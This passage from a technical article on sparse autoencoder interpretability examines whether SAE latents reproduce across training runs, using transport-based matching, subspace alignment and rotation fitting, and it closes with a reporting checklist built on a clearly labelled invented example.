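and the best plan keeps the total of cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ low. A latent's weight can go to several partners, so the method handles splitting better than one-to-one matching does.

Suppose a latent in run A corresponds to two latents in run B. The two add the same direction but fire on different inputs, and one has 70% of the original's energy while the other has 30%. The only possible plan sends 70% of the weight to the first and 30% to the second. Their activation similarities with the original are √0.7 ≈ 0.84 and √0.3 ≈ 0.55, so the costs per unit of weight are 0.33 and 0.90, and the total cost is 0.50. The smaller latent accounts for 54% of that total, though it has only 30% of the energy.

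In trained SAEs, low-energy latents also account for a disproportionate share of the transport cost. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs at each of two widths on GPT-2, Pythia 160M and TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. They ranked the latents by energy and split them into groups with about 50%, 40% and 10% of the total. The group with half the energy accounted for 16–29% of the transport cost, while the group with a tenth accounted for 28–40%. They measured energy on neutral documents but costs on documents about animals and families, where the weakest latents may be more active than usual. They also give no confidence intervals for these shares. Still, the gap is large, and it fits the finding that unstable latents fire less often.

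A single score for a whole dictionary can be poor mainly because of latents that contribute little. One way to check this with a subspace score is to multiply each decoder direction by the square root of its latent's energy before calculating the captured share, and to report the result next to the unweighted one. Energy is an imperfect measure of importance, though, because the partly aligned latents that Delisle and Tan found have a lot of energy, much of which cancels out in the reconstruction.

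The transport plan also shows how lopsided a match can be, so whether two latents count as the same can depend on which one a researcher starts from. In one pair from a smaller TinyStories model, both latents fired on "mom", "dad" and "my". Of the first latent's weight, 98.75% went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight.

Scores based on firing also depend on the text. In that smaller model, the average cost between runs was 2.6% higher on documents about families than on documents about animals, and the cost was higher for all 190 pairs of 20 SAEs. The three larger models, with ten runs each, showed no clear difference. Absolute costs also require careful interpretation, because Suvorikova and colleagues add a penalty that spreads each latent's weight over more partners, so comparing a dictionary with itself can give a cost above zero.

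### Similar performance, different latents

If two SAEs perform equally well, one might hope that they contain the same latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The smaller amounts of data were often enough for good reconstruction. One L1 SAE's reconstructions preserved 99.3% of Gemma 2 2B's predictive performance after training on 5 million activations and 99.5% after 500 million. Scores on other tests, such as how well a single latent detects a property, were also often close, and sometimes better with less data.

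The latents themselves were much less similar. The table shows the percentage of latents in Gemma 2 2B that have the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, and the percentage that also reach a cosine of 0.7 in both and so count as shared by Paulo and Belrose's rule:

| Activations | L1, same partner | L1, shared | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2 | 28.4 | 66.6 | 2.2 |
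| 25 million | 83.1 | 41.1 | 80.2 | 16.9 |
| 50 million | 85.3 | 47.3 | 83.5 | 28.9 |

Two latents being partners in both matchings is weak evidence that they respond to the same thing. In one such pair with a low cosine, the latent from the small run fired on the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner fired on mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. In a pair with a high cosine, both latents fired on comparatives, such as those followed by "than".

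The runs also probably weren't independent. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the latents have the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). This is very unlikely to happen by chance in dictionaries with at least 16,384 latents, so the runs probably started from the same weights. Starting from the same weights would explain why so many latents have the same partner in both matchings after so little training. If so, SAEs with different starting weights might share even fewer latents.

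It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from more data and how much from longer training. According to the paper, every budget had the same number of training steps, and each activation was used only once. But with batches of 2,048, using each activation once would give about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and 244,000 for 500 million. Two full-length runs would also share fewer than 100% of their latents, so 28.9% may be closer to the maximum than it looks. These doubts don't change the main point that an SAE can reconstruct almost as well as another while sharing few of its latents.

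### Different latents, similar geometry

Bhalla and colleagues found that individual latents differ but the structure they encode together is similar. They trained several types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and studied concepts that vary continuously, such as age, temperature and color. For temperature, they varied the number in the sentence "Today it's 60 degrees Fahrenheit outside."

They used optimal transport to compare the SAEs in three ways. Decoder directions aligned only weakly between SAEs. Activations on random text were slightly more consistent but still did not align clearly. On inputs that varied along one concept, however, the activations aligned strongly, so the SAEs represented an input's position along that concept in similar ways.

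This supports the idea that a group of latents can be reproducible when its members aren't. However, the comparison used different types of SAE rather than different seeds, so the weak match between decoders partly reflects the difference in type. The strong match is also partly expected because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry in some form. Interpretability depends on whether a person can find that geometry in the latents.

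Three latents can cover a circle, but in practice Bhalla and colleagues needed far more latents than a concept has dimensions before the reconstruction stopped improving, and these latents partly duplicated one another. They call this dilution. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a less technical account from the company behind the research, gives temperature as an example. One latent, labeled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end of the scale, and another, labeled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments", fires at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but a reader couldn't tell from either one that the model has a temperature scale.

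Dilution makes it difficult to choose the latents for a subspace comparison. If a concept uses 30 latents and a researcher picks the top three in each run, the spans of those three may differ even when the spans of all 30 match. Clustering latents by the similarity of their decoder directions doesn't solve this. Bhalla and colleagues took the top three latents for each of three concepts (colors, days and temperature) and tested which measures would sort them into the right groups. Cosine similarity and the correlation between activation strengths both failed.

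Two measures based on firing worked better. One is the probability that a latent fires given that another does. The other is the direct connection between two latents after accounting for all the others, estimated by fitting a statistical model of which latents fire together. This connection can be negative, which is useful because latents for neighboring parts of a scale may rarely fire together. When Bhalla and colleagues applied the second measure without labels, it recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias, along with a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific text. But they consider this kind of grouping unreliable because many latents respond to more than one thing.

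### Comparing separately trained models

Everything so far concerns SAEs trained on one model. SAEs trained on two separately trained models are harder to compare, even if the models have the same architecture, because their activation spaces needn't have the same axes. Rotating a model's activations and adjusting the weights that read and write them leaves the model's function unchanged, apart from some details of normalization. Two models might therefore have exactly corresponding features that point in unrelated directions, and the alignment between their SAEs' decoders would be close to chance.

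The remedy is to fit a rotation first. Run both models on the same text, subtract the means, and write X and Y for the two sets of activations, with one column per token. The rotation R that makes ‖R X − Y‖² as small as possible comes from a singular value decomposition:

Y Xᵀ = U S Wᵀ, so R = U Wᵀ

(R may include a reflection.) One then applies R to the decoder directions from the first model and calculates the alignment as usual.

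Fitting the rotation R can by itself raise the alignment score. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 768 · 767 / 2 = 294,528 free parameters, while specifying a 100-dimensional subspace takes only 100 · 668 = 66,800. If R is fitted to the same two groups of latents being compared, the alignment will always be 1, because for any two 100-dimensional subspaces there is a rotation that maps one onto the other.

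Fitting R to the activations is much safer but not entirely safe. If both models' activations vary mostly in a few dimensions, R will tend to map those dimensions onto each other, even if they represent different things. A fair baseline is the score obtained after pairing each activation in the first model with one from an unrelated token in the second and refitting R. The amount by which the real score exceeds this baseline is the evidence that the models have corresponding subspaces.

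Comparing models with activation spaces of different sizes requires a more general linear map, or a method like Lan and colleagues', which pairs latents by their activations. A general map can stretch directions as well as rotate them, so it has even more freedom to fit, which makes the shuffled baseline more important.

### A harmless choice of basis, or a failure

When few latents match individually but their subspaces align well, the runs may differ only in basis, in which case the mismatch is not a problem. Bhalla and colleagues take this view of concepts that vary continuously. The masking test also suggests that most unstable latents matter little.

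This reading is right for anyone who uses the whole subspace. If run A has the east and north latents from earlier and run B has northeast and northwest, both pairs span the same plane, so projecting it out of an activation gives the same result in both runs. So does moving an activation along a path within the plane. Bhalla and colleagues used directions from a principal component analysis to move activations through the average positions for successive temperatures, and the model's words for the weather changed smoothly.

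The two runs differ for someone who works with single latents. Suppose the activation is (1, 1), one unit east and one unit north. In run A, both latents fire with strength 1, and removing the east latent leaves the north component in place. In run B, only the northeast latent fires, with strength 1.41, and removing it leaves nothing. Two researchers who each removed one active latent, one in each run, would draw different conclusions about the same model. Steering has the same problem, because amplifying the latent for a concept pushes the activation in a direction that depends on the seed. Bhalla and colleagues argue that, with a curved concept, it can also push the activation into a region that the model's activations never occupy.

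Audits are the most worrying case. An auditor might read an SAE's labels to check whether a model represents something it shouldn't. If the relevant latent has a reappearance rate of 0.05, a freshly trained SAE has only a one in twenty chance of containing a latent that points the same way. The subspace may be there in every run, but this doesn't help an auditor who relies on labels, because only individual latents are labeled.

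High alignment also doesn't show that the runs differ only in their choice of basis. If each run has learned a different selection of real directions, as may be the case with GPT-2's spelling fragments, then each run misses directions that another found, which matters even to a researcher who would accept any basis.

To conclude that differences between runs are harmless, we need evidence that the runs cover the same content in different ways, and a practical method for finding the right group of latents in each run. No general method exists yet. Until one does, a claim about a single latent needs evidence about that latent: how often it reappears across runs, whether its counterparts fire on the same inputs, and whether removing them has the same effect. A good subspace score for the latent's group doesn't make up for failing these tests.

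### A reporting checklist

The table lists what a reader needs to judge an alignment score. The last column gives an invented example for a language model with 1,024-dimensional activations.

| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether it concerns a subspace or single latents | Latents for dates share a subspace across runs |
| Reference | Its source, and whether the score measures agreement or recovery | Other runs, so agreement only |
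| Runs | Number, SAE type, width, L0, explained variance and starting decoders | 10 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, L0 of 64, explained variance of 0.88, different random starts |
| Direction matches | Threshold and share of latents with a match | On average, 65 of 185 date latents (35%) at a cosine of 0.7 |
| Group | Selection rule and size | The 120 date latents without a match, grouped by which latents fire together on news text |
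| Score | Formula, rank and results at other ranks | Captured share of 0.52 at r = 20, with the same pattern from r = 10 to r = 40 |
| Chance level and ceiling | Both, at the same rank | 0.02 and 0.61 |
| Controls | Other latents from the same runs, and a model with random weights | 0.15 for 120 unrelated latents, 0.05 for random weights |
| Firing | Activation similarity, and the documents used | 0.41 for the closest pairs, on news text |
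| Effect of the subspace | Change in the model's behavior after removing it, in each run | Accuracy on date questions falls from 91% to 58% in run A and 60% in run B, or to 90% for a random subspace |
| Effect of one latent | Change after removing the most active latent, in each run | Accuracy falls to 71% in run A and 88% in run B |
| Rotation | For separately trained models, the fitting method and the score with shuffled pairs | Not needed, since there is only one model |

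In this invented case, the captured share is 85% of the way from chance to the ceiling, since (0.52 − 0.02) / (0.61 − 0.02) = 0.85. The controls score far lower, and removing either run's subspace does about the same damage. The researcher can reasonably claim that the runs share a subspace that the model uses for dates. But removing the most active latent lowers performance by 20 percentage points in one run and 3 in the other, so the researcher shouldn't present either latent as the model's representation of dates.
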